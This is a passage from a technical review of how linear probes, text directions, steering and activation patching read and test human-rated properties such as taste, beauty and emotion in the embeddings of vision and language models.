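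The researchers fitted ridge probes on CLIP's image vectors to predict the average ratings, using five-fold cross-validation. They fitted the same kind of probe on a text embedding of the food's name (such as "apple" or "cake") and on a representation based on distances between raw pixels. They also tested CLIP without any fitting, by embedding one short statement for each question, such as "This is a tasty food" for taste, and computing each picture's cosine similarity to it. The table gives correlations with the average ratings.

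| Method | Liking | Taste | Healthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on CLIP's image vectors | 0.771 | 0.792 | 0.944 |
| Probe on the food's name | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.926 |
| Probe on pixel distances | 0.189 | 0.302 | 0.179 |
| CLIP sentence, no fitting | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

A weighted sum of an image vector's values can predict healthiness, but the vector for the sentence about healthy food gives poor weights for that sum.

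Kojima and colleagues attribute the sentences' weak results to CLIP's general-purpose training, and perhaps to cultural differences between its mostly English training text and the Japanese raters. The missing subtraction may matter as much, because without it each sentence's scores include the unwanted g·x term. A researcher could test this by subtracting an opposite such as "This is junk food". Subtracting "This is an unhealthy food" might work less well, because Bux and colleagues found that words differing only by a negating prefix have nearly identical text embeddings, so the difference between them would be mostly noise.

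A food's name alone predicts healthiness almost as well as its picture. A healthiness probe may therefore do little more than identify the food and assign its typical rating. The picture improves predictions more for liking and taste, presumably because the appearance of the particular dish matters for those ratings.

Kojima and colleagues also fitted a probe to each person's own ratings. The correlations averaged 0.674 for liking, 0.660 for taste and 0.835 for healthiness. They treated each person's weights as a description of their preferences, and found that picky eaters' weights for liking and taste pointed further away from healthy foods. The probes fitted liking ratings less well for people who reported more psychiatric symptoms (p = 0.024). That result is tentative because it is one of several comparisons and uses the fit to all the pictures rather than held-out predictions.

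### Do encoders agree about elegant shapes?

Without human ratings, a researcher can at least check whether different encoders rank the same objects alike. Bux and colleagues did this for six encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP 2 and a recent embedding model from the Qwen family. They rendered 4,950 three-dimensional objects in ten categories, such as chairs, jars and cars, in plain grey so that only shape could affect the scores. They averaged each object's vector over eight viewpoints. For each pair of opposed adjectives, they correlated the rankings from every pair of encoders and averaged the 15 correlations.

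| Adjectives | Example | Opposed pair | Positive word only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | tall–short | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Affective | elegant–messy | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Unrelated to shape | loud–quiet | 0.14 | 0.21 |

With opposed pairs, the encoders agree almost as well on affective qualities as on geometry, and much better than on irrelevant words. With only the positive word, the gap in agreement between affective and irrelevant words shrinks from 0.23 to 0.06. The algebra above predicts this, because a single word's score includes a component unrelated to its meaning. Putting the adjectives in a phrase with the object's name, such as "a modern chair", raises agreement on all three kinds of word but leaves the gap at 0.23.

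Agreement varies a lot with the word pair and the object category. On the three affective pairs that Bux and colleagues used for every category, it ranged from 0.21 for bookshelves to 0.51 for jars. It averaged 0.53 for "minimalist–ornate", but for "natural–artificial" it was no higher than for the irrelevant words. The encoders tended to agree when a text direction lay along the main ways the objects in a category differ (rank correlation 0.72 for affective pairs). Agreement may be low for the grey bookshelves because they don't differ much in anything the encoders connect with luxury.

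Bux and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show that people would call the same chairs elegant. Random directions produced no agreement between the encoders (−0.003), but the irrelevant word "loud" produced slight agreement about grey objects. The encoders probably learned similar associations from similar captions, and their agreement about "elegant" could have the same cause.

### Emotion vectors from stories and faces

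In a generative vision-language model, text and images pass through the same layers, so a researcher can compute one vector from each and compare them directly. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, did this in three models with about 8 billion parameters each: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3. They studied anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Their material came from seven sources:

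- stories written by three different language models
- two sets of real faces, AffectNet and RAF-DB
- computer-generated portraits
- computer-generated scenes meant to evoke an emotion

For each model and source, they took activations about two-thirds of the way through the layers. They averaged over each story's tokens from the 50th on, or over all of an image's tokens, and then over all items with the same emotion. This gives a class mean μₑ for each emotion e. The emotion vector is

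vₑ ∝ (I − UUᵀ)(μₑ − μ̄)

where μ̄ is the average of the six class means. The columns of U are the main directions along which neutral items vary, enough of them to cover at least half of that variance. Multiplying by I − UUᵀ removes these directions, because differences that also occur among neutral stories or faces are unlikely to be about emotion. The last step scales each vector to length 1.

Across 36 combinations of model and sources, the text and image vectors for the same emotion within one model had a cosine of 0.15 to 0.31. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 or less, so the vectors are related, but they are far from the same direction.

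### Matching relations without matching vectors

Two sets of vectors can be arranged in the same way even if each vector points in a different direction from its counterpart. Here is an example with three emotions in two dimensions.

| Emotion | Vector from text | Vector from images | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Sadness | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 |
| Anger | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

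Each text vector points in a different direction from its image counterpart, but anger has a cosine of 0.6 with sadness and −0.6 with happiness in both columns. These cosines match because a 90-degree rotation maps every text vector to its image counterpart, and rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the angles between them.

Xing and colleagues tested for this by finding the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that best maps five of the text vectors to their image counterparts. They then applied it to the held-out sixth text vector and measured the cosine between the result and the sixth image vector. For AffectNet and the two computer-generated sources, the average cosine over held-out emotions was between 0.29 and 0.53. All 27 comparisons were more than two standard deviations above permutation controls. These controls matter more than the size of the cosine because even mismatched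 emotions might give a cosine above zero. Every vector is a deviation from the same average of six, so the other five partly determine it.

RAF-DB was the exception. Its cosines with text ranged from 0.08 to 0.21, and only four of nine comparisons passed the same threshold. Its disgust vectors were closer to happiness, and its fear vectors closer to anger, than those from the other sources. The choice of source generally mattered more than the choice of model. On one measure of how well the relations among vectors match between two sets, where 1 means identical, the median was 0.95 for different models with the same source and 0.66 for different sources in the same model. Different image datasets can therefore give different emotion directions, even within one model.

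The direction along which the six emotion vectors differed most matched human valence ratings fairly consistently, while the second matched arousal for some sources but not others. With only six emotions, such correlations can be high by chance, so this is weaker evidence than the held-out test.

Xing and colleagues also compared vectors for the same emotion in two models, Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL. The cosines were near zero, which is unsurprising because nothing makes separately trained models use the same coordinates. The researchers then ran 3,000 ordinary photographs through both models and, without using emotion labels, found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations. This rotation raised the average cosine for AffectNet's emotions to 0.47, and one fitted to neutral faces instead raised it to 0.70. Much of the mismatch between the models is therefore a difference in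 coordinates that ordinary pictures are enough to correct.

That correction needs pictures that both models have processed. Similarly, turning text directions into image directions requires some concepts for which both directions are known. Matching relations alone don't make a text direction for beauty work on photographs.

### Steering images with text vectors, and text with image vectors

Another way to test whether text and images share a direction is to make a vector from one and add it while a model generates the other. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, ran this test on three models that generate both text and images with the same weights (UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid). For each of eight concepts, they made 100 pairs of sentences that differ only in the last word ("a person is happy", "a person is sad").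 They also made 100 pairs of images, each by editing a picture in two opposite ways. Each vector is the average difference within the pairs.

A language model then judged whether the steered or unsteered outputs showed more of the concept. Zeng and colleagues report a *recovery* score, which is the success of the transferred vector divided by the success of a vector made from the same kind of input as the output. A score of 1 means the two vectors work equally well. The scores are averages over the models and layers.

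| Concept | Text vector, steering images | Image vector, steering text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion (sad–happy) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour (blue–red) | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Depth (far–near) | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Chaos | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left–right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Emotion vectors transfer almost perfectly between text and images, whichever they come from. Left–right vectors don't transfer either way, but this may have little to do with transfer, because they barely worked even within a single modality, except for moderate success with images in UniAR. Size vectors transfer from text to images but mostly not from images to text. Zeng and colleagues separately examined a vector for camera angle, which steered images cleanly but never changed the next word in a text.

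Scores above 1 don't mean that text is the better source in general. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, vectors made from images steered images weakly, so the text vectors were compared against a low baseline. The text vectors also come from the activation at the word "happy" or "sad", so they may capture mainly the meaning of that word, which a text-to-image model is trained to depict.

Some vectors for concepts that seem to belong to one modality also affected another. A vector for formal rather than colloquial language produced images with more formal clothes and rooms, although the formal and colloquial sentences used to make it had the same content. A vector for low image resolution made text shorter and less detailed.

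The geometry in UniAR fits the account of the modality gap given above. In its middle layers, the average happy image was over ten times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. Text and images therefore occupy separate regions there too, but the happy–sad vectors from text and from images had a cosine of 0.47, higher than any text–image cosine Xing and colleagues found before alignment. The models differ, but tightly matched pairs may also give cleaner vectors than unrelated stories and faces.

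Five of the eight concepts had cosines between 0.14 and 0.60 in those layers, while size, depth and left–right were near zero. Vectors with higher cosines tended to transfer better, but the rank correlation was a moderate 0.38 over all models and layers. Depth transferred well on average despite its low cosine in UniAR. As with probes, the angle between two directions does not reliably predict whether one can replace the other.

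### A valence axis from nine emotions

The evidence for sound is more limited. In Deng and colleagues' test, cosine similarities with words such as "bright" hardly tracked ratings of instrument timbre. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) claims much better results for valence, using a method that needs no opposed pair. For each of eight emotions and a neutral category, the method averages the embeddings of about 50 short passages into a *centroid*. The valence axis is the direction along which the nine centroids differ most. For images and sounds, the method uses pictures or clips sorted by emotion instead of passages.

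For text, the axis ranked a positive film-review sentence above a negative one with a probability of 0.772, compared with 0.828 for a probe fitted to 6,920 labels. The nine emotion words alone gave 0.50, the same as guessing. Radwan calls the axis label-free, but the best layer differs between models, and finding it normally requires some labelled sentences.

The claims for images and sound need more caution because they come from a single-author preprint, and some of its descriptions of the data are doubtful. The preprint reports a correlation of 0.636 with crowdworkers' valence ratings of 11,811 EmoSet pictures. EmoSet is known for its emotion category labels, so the claim that it includes valence ratings needs checking against EmoSet's own paper. If the valence scores were assigned by category, the correlation would measure agreement with those scores rather than with people's ratings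 of each picture.

For sound, Radwan reports a score of 0.906 on ESC-50, a set of environmental recordings such as animal and weather sounds. This score is an average over 50 tests, each separating one category of sound from all the others, so it doesn't measure valence. With two valence classes, the score was about 0.76, but the source of those valence labels needs checking.

Radwan's main evidence for a shared direction is that a classifier fitted to valence scores from text also works on images, sounds and brain recordings. This shows that each kind of input has an axis that works on its own data, but not that anything transfers between kinds of input. Each axis is made from examples of its own kind, and the classifier only multiplies an item's score on that axis by one number and adds another. If the multiplier is positive, this can't change the order of the items, and the reported measure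 depends only on their order. Images therefore score 0.961 whether the classifier was fitted to text, sound or brain recordings.

The method went wrong on the brain recordings, which come from 123 people watching emotional videos. The direction along which the nine centroids differed most put joy and fear on the same side, so it resembled arousal more than valence, and it scored 0.512. Radwan replaced it with a supervised axis, a classifier fitted to valence labels, which scored 0.720 on people it hadn't been fitted to.

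Radwan also reports seven tests in which the method failed on categorical concepts. It didn't separate broad classes of objects in photographs, and it did no better than random directions on AxBench's 500 text concepts. When Radwan applied it to five concepts together, it scored 0.52, while directions fitted to each concept scored 0.78. These failures make sense because the method always returns the largest difference among the centroids. For stories about emotions, that difference is valence. A set of object classes may have no single difference that runs from less to more, and the method wouldn't show that.

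## What does linear accessibility say beyond the information being present?

An encoder computes its embedding from the photograph alone, so the embedding can't contain information about beauty that the photograph lacks. A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the embedding's values can extract information that a weighted sum of the pixel values would mostly miss.

### The information argument

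Pimentel and colleagues made this argument about language models. They measure information as *mutual information*, written I(Y; X), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y for a predictor with unlimited data and computing power. If Y is a photograph's rating, X is the photograph and E is its embedding, then

I(Y; E) ≤ I(Y; X)

This is the *data-processing inequality*. It holds because a predictor given the photograph can run the encoder first, and so can do everything that a predictor given the embedding can.

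For BERT, Pimentel and colleagues prove that the two sides are equal under the mild assumption that no two sentences get exactly the same vectors. Each set of vectors then identifies its sentence, so an unlimited predictor could look up the sentence and make its prediction from that. The same reasoning applies to any collection of photographs whose embeddings are all different.

The inequality also holds from one layer to the next. Conwell and colleagues' probes became more accurate with depth, even though the deeper layers can't have contained more information about beauty than the earlier layers they were computed from.

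Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, not about BERT. Likewise, a perfect probe for beauty would only show how far photographs determine beauty ratings. Pimentel and colleagues suggest studying *ease of extraction* instead, but they don't define it. The number of layers in a probe doesn't measure it, because a network with a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if it is wide enough.

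### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition. They fix a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear functions, and define the *usable information* in E about Y as

I_V(E → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | E)

The surprise of an actual rating is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave it. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise that any allowed predictor can achieve without seeing the embedding, and H_V(Y | E) is the lowest that any can achieve with it. Usable information is H_V(Y) minus H_V(Y | E), which is how much the embedding reduces the lowest achievable average surprise.

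If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. For a linear probe, let each prediction be a normal distribution with variance ½, centred on a weighted sum of the embedding plus a constant. The surprise is then the squared error plus a constant, which gives

I_V(E → Y) = variance of the ratings − mean squared error = R² × variance of the ratings

If the mean ratings have a variance of 1.2 and the best linear probe has an R² of 0.80, the embedding has 0.96 squared rating points of linearly usable information. An R² on held-out photographs therefore estimates linearly usable information as a fraction of the variance in the mean ratings.

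Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything in the original text but is almost useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Decrypting the message greatly increases its usable information without adding any mutual information. An image encoder can similarly make the information in pixels more usable. In Kojima and colleagues' study of food, for example, a probe predicted liking far better from CLIP's vectors than from pixel distances.

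### Description length

Two encoders can give equally accurate probes even though one probe needs far more rated photographs to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine accuracy and effort in a single number. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the embeddings, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block without any model. Both then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, and so on. The total length is

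L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pⱼ(yⱼ)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block and K is the number of possible labels. The sum covers all later photographs, and pⱼ(yⱼ) is the probability that the current probe gives to photograph j's actual label. Labels that the probe predicts confidently and correctly add almost nothing to the code length, so an encoder gets a short code if a probe can learn the labels from few examples.

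For example, a probe might be trained on increasing numbers of photographs from a set of 200 labelled "beautiful" or "not beautiful". With encoder A, the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.80 after 25 photographs, 0.85 after 50 and 0.90 after 100. With encoder B, it performs at chance until it has been trained on 100 photographs, when it also reaches 0.90.

| Photographs sent | Bits with encoder A | Bits with encoder B |
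|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 26 to 50 | 8 | 25 |
| 51 to 100 | 12 | 50 |
| 101 to 200 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 60 | 115 |

The final probes are equally good, but B's code is almost twice as long.

Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's random labels, using a probe with two hidden layers. At ELMo's first layer, the probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random labels, but the code was 96 kilobits long for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. Sending the labels without a probe took about 5,100 kilobits. On vectors that ignored context, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real labels still had the shorter code, at 173 kilobits against 302. One likely reason is that a probe can guess a new word's real part of speech from similar words, but has to see each word to learn its random label.

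The formula applies to class labels, so a researcher would first need to divide the ratings into classes, for example by a median split. They could instead keep the graded ratings and plot R² against the number of photographs used for fitting.

### When the group means coincide

A linear probe can fail completely on a property that the embedding determines exactly. Suppose people like a room when its lighting and colours are both warm or both cool, and dislike it otherwise. One dimension of the embedding is +1 for warm light and −1 for cool light, and another encodes colours the same way. The four combinations are equally common.

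| Light | Colours | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 6 |
| −1 | −1 | 6 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 |

The liked and disliked rooms both average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. No weighted sum of the two dimensions correlates with the rating. Ridge and logistic regression both give each dimension a weight of zero, so ridge regression predicts a rating of 4 for every room and logistic regression predicts a probability of one half. A straight line that separates one of the four corners from the rest classifies 75% of the rooms correctly, but these methods don't find it, and its scores still don't correlate with the ratings.

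In a real sample, the group means would differ slightly by chance. Scaling that difference to length 1 to make a concept vector hides how small it was, which is another reason to report the original length.

A network with two hidden units solves the problem. Let a and b be the two dimensions, and let

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, −a − b)

Then h₁ + h₂ is 2 when the signs match and 0 when they don't, so 2 + 2(h₁ + h₂) gives every rating exactly. If the dimensions take other values, |a + b| − |a − b| is positive exactly when the signs match. Computing this expression takes four hidden units.

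Adding a third dimension equal to a × b to this encoder would add no information, but a linear probe would then predict the ratings perfectly. The linearly usable information would rise from 0 to 4 squared rating points, the full variance of the ratings.

Something like this has happened in a trained network. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the usual linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model answered about 95% of new problems correctly, but a linear probe on the same hidden activations reached only about 20%. The activations contained the answer, since the nonlinear output layer could extract it, but a linear probe mostly couldn't.

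### Other reasons for a null result

A failed linear probe is therefore only weak evidence that a property is absent, and Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from such a failure as an inappropriate use of probing. The property may be encoded nonlinearly, but the probe could also have failed for several more ordinary reasons.

- **Too few items.** With only 50 rated photographs, a researcher using encoder B above would find nothing. If the score is still rising as photographs are added, the probe needs more of them.
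- **Unreliable ratings.** If the mean ratings have a reliability of 0.3, a probe that explains half of the real variance will have an R² of about 0.15. Noisy ratings also make the weights harder to estimate.
- **The wrong pooling.** A spider may affect how people feel about a photograph while filling only one of its 196 patches. Averaging the patch vectors divides any change in that one vector by 196.
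- **A curved relation.** Suppose people rate rooms of low, medium and high complexity at 3, 6 and 3. If the embedding encodes complexity as −1, 0 and 1, its covariance with the rating is zero.
- **A category-specific code.** If strong colours make food more appealing and portraits less so, the two effects can cancel in a mixed collection. This is the same-sign problem again, with the type of picture as one of the two features. A separate probe for each type would find both effects.

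It also helps to run the same procedure on a property that other studies have decoded from the same encoder. If that fails too, the procedure is probably at fault.

The choice of layer can matter as much as any of these. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) fitted ridge probes at every layer of ten language models for 58 properties of English words. Most of the properties, including valence, arousal and concreteness, came from human ratings or reaction times, and the rest were measures such as word frequency. Five of the models were text encoders such as BERT, and five were generative models with up to 32 billion parameters.

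The researchers also compared three ways of obtaining each word's vector: giving the model the word alone, putting it in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and averaging its vectors over 50 ordinary sentences. Providing context improved the readout for every property, with a median gain of about 0.11 in R². Results from isolated words alone would have underestimated what the models make accessible.

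Their main measure was selectivity, here the R² for the real values minus the R² for shuffled ones. By this measure, the last layer was not the best for any property in any model. But shuffled values gave negative R², as low as −0.58, so subtracting it raises the score, and does so most where the probe overfits most. Plain R² is easier to interpret, and it gives different results for the text encoders.

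| Last fifth of the layers | Generative models | Text encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the best layer, by selectivity | 0.9% of cases | 7.4% of cases |
| Contains the best layer, by R² | 0.5% of cases | 29.7% of cases |
| Average loss of R² against the best layer | 0.051 | 0.027 |

The evidence against using late layers is strong for generative models and moderate for text encoders, though the average loss from using them is small in both. Properties such as frequency were easiest to read from early layers, and valence and concreteness from later ones. These results may not apply to images, because Conwell and colleagues found that accuracy in image networks rose almost steadily with depth.

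Tikhomirova and Wulff interpret a lower score in such profiles as lower accessibility, not as missing information. They say that later layers may simply transform the information into a form that is harder to read linearly. Many of their properties are correlated, so the profiles don't separate one property from another. They also warn that a high score doesn't guarantee that a model will use or express the property.

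### Simple probes or the best available probe?

A small network can recover information that a linear probe misses. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives the usual reason for not always using one, which is that a more flexible probe may solve the task itself instead of decoding an answer that is already there. The study probed language and vision-language models for directions, angles and orientations. Nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones but led to the same conclusions about which model did better and at which layers accuracy rose and fell.

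Barez and colleagues add that a very flexible probe may exploit noise. Testing on a large held-out set mostly removes that risk, because no probe can predict the ratings of new photographs from noise. But the probe could still compute the property itself instead of reading it from the embedding. A large enough probe on raw pixels is a vision network trained on beauty ratings, so its success would not be evidence about any encoder.

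Pimentel and colleagues prefer the most accurate probe, whatever its size, because any imperfect probe underestimates mutual information by an amount that depends on its errors. A weak probe can therefore make an embedding appear to lack information it contains. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks of different sizes and kept the one that did best on validation data.

Even so, their estimates also depended on how easily the probes could learn from the vectors. In Turkish, BERT's vectors appeared to contain 4.2% less information about parts of speech than vectors that identify only the word, which is impossible in theory because BERT's vectors also identify the word. The estimate was lower because the probes had limited data and the simpler vectors were easier to learn from. This problem would be worse with a few hundred rated photographs, so the "best available probe" would still measure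 ease of extraction to a large degree.

The most accurate probe gives a lower bound on how much information an embedding contains. That amount is less interesting for comparing encoders because an encoder cannot add information to its input (the data-processing inequality). A linear probe instead measures how much of the information a single weighted sum can recover. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may show whether later computation could easily use the information.

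For ratings, it makes sense to report both the linear probe's score and the score of a small nonlinear network tested on the same photographs. The gap between the two scores was small for Sonthalia and colleagues' aesthetic ratings but large for the sideways turn of a head, and neither score alone would have shown this.

### Why do linear readouts work so often?

Training encourages a dual encoder to make whatever distinguishes captions linearly readable from the image embedding, including beauty as far as captions mention it. CLIP, for example, compares a picture with a caption by the dot product of their embeddings. Which of two captions scores higher therefore depends on the picture's projection onto the difference between the caption embeddings, just as with the directions made from words.

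*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) studies linear readouts that are trained on some combinations of concepts, such as cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and also work on all the others. It proves that this generalization requires each embedding to be a sum of one part per concept. The step from "dog" to "cat" must be the same indoors and outdoors, and it must be perpendicular to the step from "indoors" to "outdoors".

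If beauty had this structure, it couldn't have a category-specific code, but the proof covers concepts with two values, not graded ratings. It also assumes that the readouts are linear, succeed on every combination, and make the same predictions when retrained on a different set of combinations. Uselis and colleagues found only part of this structure in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, and more of it in models that handled new combinations better.

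Captions can't be the whole explanation, because Conwell and colleagues also read beauty from networks trained on pictures alone. For language models, another candidate is the output layer, which scores each possible next token by a dot product with the final activation. Saurez and colleagues base a theorem on this. They consider transformers that generate text, in which

- each layer adds its result to the vector it receives,
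- attention passes information between positions through linear maps,
- the same parameters apply at every position, and
- the output layer is linear.

According to the theorem, if a "communicable" feature is decoded through one of the linear maps, the relevant part of the activation lies in a subspace that is the same in every context. To see why, suppose the decoded value is w·h, where h is the activation. If two contexts give the same value, their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The relevant part of the activation therefore lies along w, which doesn't change with the context.

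The theorem's definition counts a feature as communicable only if it occurs in more than one context and a linear map can recover it. The theorem thus assumes linear readability and derives a fixed subspace from it. It doesn't explain why a property should be linearly readable.

The definition allows a feature to take any kind of value, so it doesn't exclude human-rated properties, but the paper doesn't show that they qualify. The definition also requires exact recovery in every context, while a probe with an R² of 0.8 recovers a rating only approximately. The theorem doesn't cover CLIP's image encoder, although it could apply to the language model inside a generative vision-language model.

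All eight of the paper's main tests sort text into classes, such as animals or countries. The test closest to a rating task sorts sentences into six emotions. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, directions taken from the emotion words classified 52% of sentences correctly at the best attention head, compared with 17% for guessing.

The arithmetic experiment is better evidence for the general idea, though it tested only one small model on one artificial task. With a nonlinear output layer, some training runs produced a code that a linear probe could read and others didn't. A linear output layer would have required such a code.

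A property may be linearly readable simply because embeddings have many dimensions. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a large enough collection of random nonlinear features allows an accurate linear readout of any sufficiently smooth property. In their simulation, about 100 features from a random, untrained network were enough to read two hidden variables almost perfectly. Photographs are much harder for untrained encoders, which did far worse than trained ones on the AVA aesthetic ratings, so having many dimensions doesn't explain the trained encoders' results.

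Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also run the regression in reverse to measure how much of the embedding's variance the property explains. The two regressions can give very different results. For example, if an embedding has 768 standardised, uncorrelated dimensions that each correlate with beauty at 0.032, a linear probe that combines them explains about 79% of the variance in beauty, but beauty explains only 0.1% of the variance in the embedding.

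In the simulation, a linear probe recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly from both the random network and one trained with a penalty on large weights. But the reverse score with 1,024 features was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for the trained one. Six pretrained vision transformers, including CLIP, fell between these extremes when tested on computer-generated scenes. Their embeddings had more linear structure than random features, but the properties a probe could recover were far from the main source of variation in them.

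## Does the model use what a probe can read?

A model *uses* a property at some point in its computation if changing how the property is represented there changes the model's output. Fitting a probe can't test this because it leaves the model's computation unchanged. Suppose a generative model writes a one-sentence description of each photograph, and a probe on one of its layers predicts beauty ratings well. We shift that layer's activations along one direction so that a photograph's probe score goes from low to high, and the model still writes the same sentence. For that photograph, the sentence doesn't depend on that direction at that layer, even though the probe is accurate.

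A model can use a direction for one output and not for another. For example, a beauty direction might affect the model's answer to "Is this photograph beautiful?" but not its answer to "How many people are in this photograph?"

### Dual encoders

For the final image vector of a dual encoder, we can calculate the effect of an edit without an experiment. Let x be CLIP's image vector and t a text vector. If we add α times a direction v to x before it is scaled to length 1, the dot product of the two becomes

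(x + αv)·t = x·t + α(v·t)

The dot product changes by α(v·t), and if v is perpendicular to t, it doesn't change at all.

Photograph A from the first section has the embedding (2, 5, 1), and the beauty direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Adding twice the direction to the embedding gives (3.2, 5, 2.6).

| Text vector | v·t | Dot product, before and after | Cosine, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.64 | 3.80, 5.08 | 0.69, 0.78 |
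| (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.18, 0.15 |

The second caption's cosine falls even though its dot product stays the same, because the edit makes the image vector longer. Scaling divides both captions' dot products by the same length, so it can't change which caption fits this photograph better, although it can change which of several photographs best fits a caption.

A dual encoder uses a direction if that direction affects the similarity between images and texts. Almost any direction has a non-zero dot product with some text, so a test of use should compare the effect across texts. A beauty direction should affect similarity to "a beautiful picture" more than similarity to "a sharp picture". A fitted direction can predict ratings well but lie mostly along dimensions in which text vectors hardly differ, so that it has little effect on which caption fits best.

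### Four tests for generative models

In a generative model, many nonlinear layers follow the edited activation, so no such simple formula gives the edit's effect. Researchers use four main tests instead.

The *directional derivative* is the basis of Kim and colleagues' method, known as TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Let f(h) be the model's score for some output, such as the word "beautiful", when the activation is h. The sensitivity to a direction v is

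S = (f(h + εv) − f(h)) / ε for a vanishingly small ε, which equals ∇f(h)·v

where ∇f(h) lists the slope of the score along each dimension. The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which S is positive. A score of 0.9 means that a tiny step along v would raise the output for 90% of them, but it doesn't show by how much.

A slope also describes how the output changes only near the point where it is measured. Suppose the output is 1/(1 + exp(−5(p − 3))), where p is the projection on v. At p = 0 the slope is about 0.0000015, so the output seems not to depend on v. But moving p to 4 raises the output from almost 0 to 0.99.

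In *steering*, we replace h with h + αv, run the remaining layers and look at the output. If the output changes as predicted, but doesn't for random vectors of the same length, the later layers respond to the direction v. This doesn't show that the differences along v that occur without steering produce the model's usual answers.

*Directional ablation* applies the earlier formula for removing a nuisance direction to an activation inside the model, and the remaining layers then run. With v of length 1,

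h′ = h − (h·v)v

Photograph A's activation becomes (0.8, 5, −0.6), whose projection score is 0. Later layers may add the component back, so researchers often repeat the ablation at every layer and token. If performance drops, the output probably depended on that component in the unedited run. But a score of 0 needn't be neutral. The three photographs in the first section scored 2, 3 and 1, so a score of 0 represents an uglier photograph than any in the set. Replacing each score with the average, 2, removes the differences between photographs without lowering the average.

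*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. If the output moves towards that of the source run, the copied activation carries something that affects the output. The copied values occur naturally, which is an advantage over steering. But a whole activation carries everything the model represents at that place, so the source and target need to differ in as little as possible besides the property. We can also copy only the component along v:

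h_target + ((h_source − h_target)·v)v

### Counting objects

A small vision transformer that counts objects doesn't always use the tokens from which a probe can read the count, and it sometimes uses tokens from which a probe can't read it well. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer network on images of black squares and rectangles until it counted them without error. They then made pairs of images, one with objects A and B and the other with only A, and patched single tokens from one run into the other, layer by layer. They also fitted linear probes to predict the count from single tokens.

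In early layers, copying B's token into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the middle layers, copying A's token had the same effect, although A was in both images, so A's token must have carried some information about the total by then.

| Token and layers | Linear probe for the count | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object tokens, middle layers | Weak | Yes |
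| Object tokens, final layers | Above 90% | No |
| Class token, middle layers | About 90% | No |
| Class token, final layers | Above 90% | Yes |

The object tokens have no effect at the very end of the network because the classifier uses only the class token, which receives no information from other tokens after the last attention step. The same holds for an image encoder whose output comes from the class token alone. A probe on the average of that encoder's last-layer patch vectors can therefore predict beauty from vectors that cannot affect the output.

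Huang and Chang suggest that after the class token is patched in the middle layers, later attention layers still write information from the object tokens into it, which would override the patch. They call this explanation preliminary.

The probes on middle-layer object tokens may have done poorly partly because they had too little data, since the fitting set had only 750 images and each token has 768 numbers. But the patching results suggest that these tokens carry only a rough count. When an image with three objects was reduced to only its rectangle, restoring the rectangle's token from the full image raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The patterns held over 20 pairs of images, all tested on one model.

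### Emotion and intonation in speech

Speech models often give poor answers about a speaker's emotion even when a probe can read it from their activations. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, asked five models whether recordings sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. Over two sets of recordings, the models were right 47.4% of the time on average. A linear probe on the activation that produces the answer was right 75.2% of the time for speakers it hadn't been fitted to.

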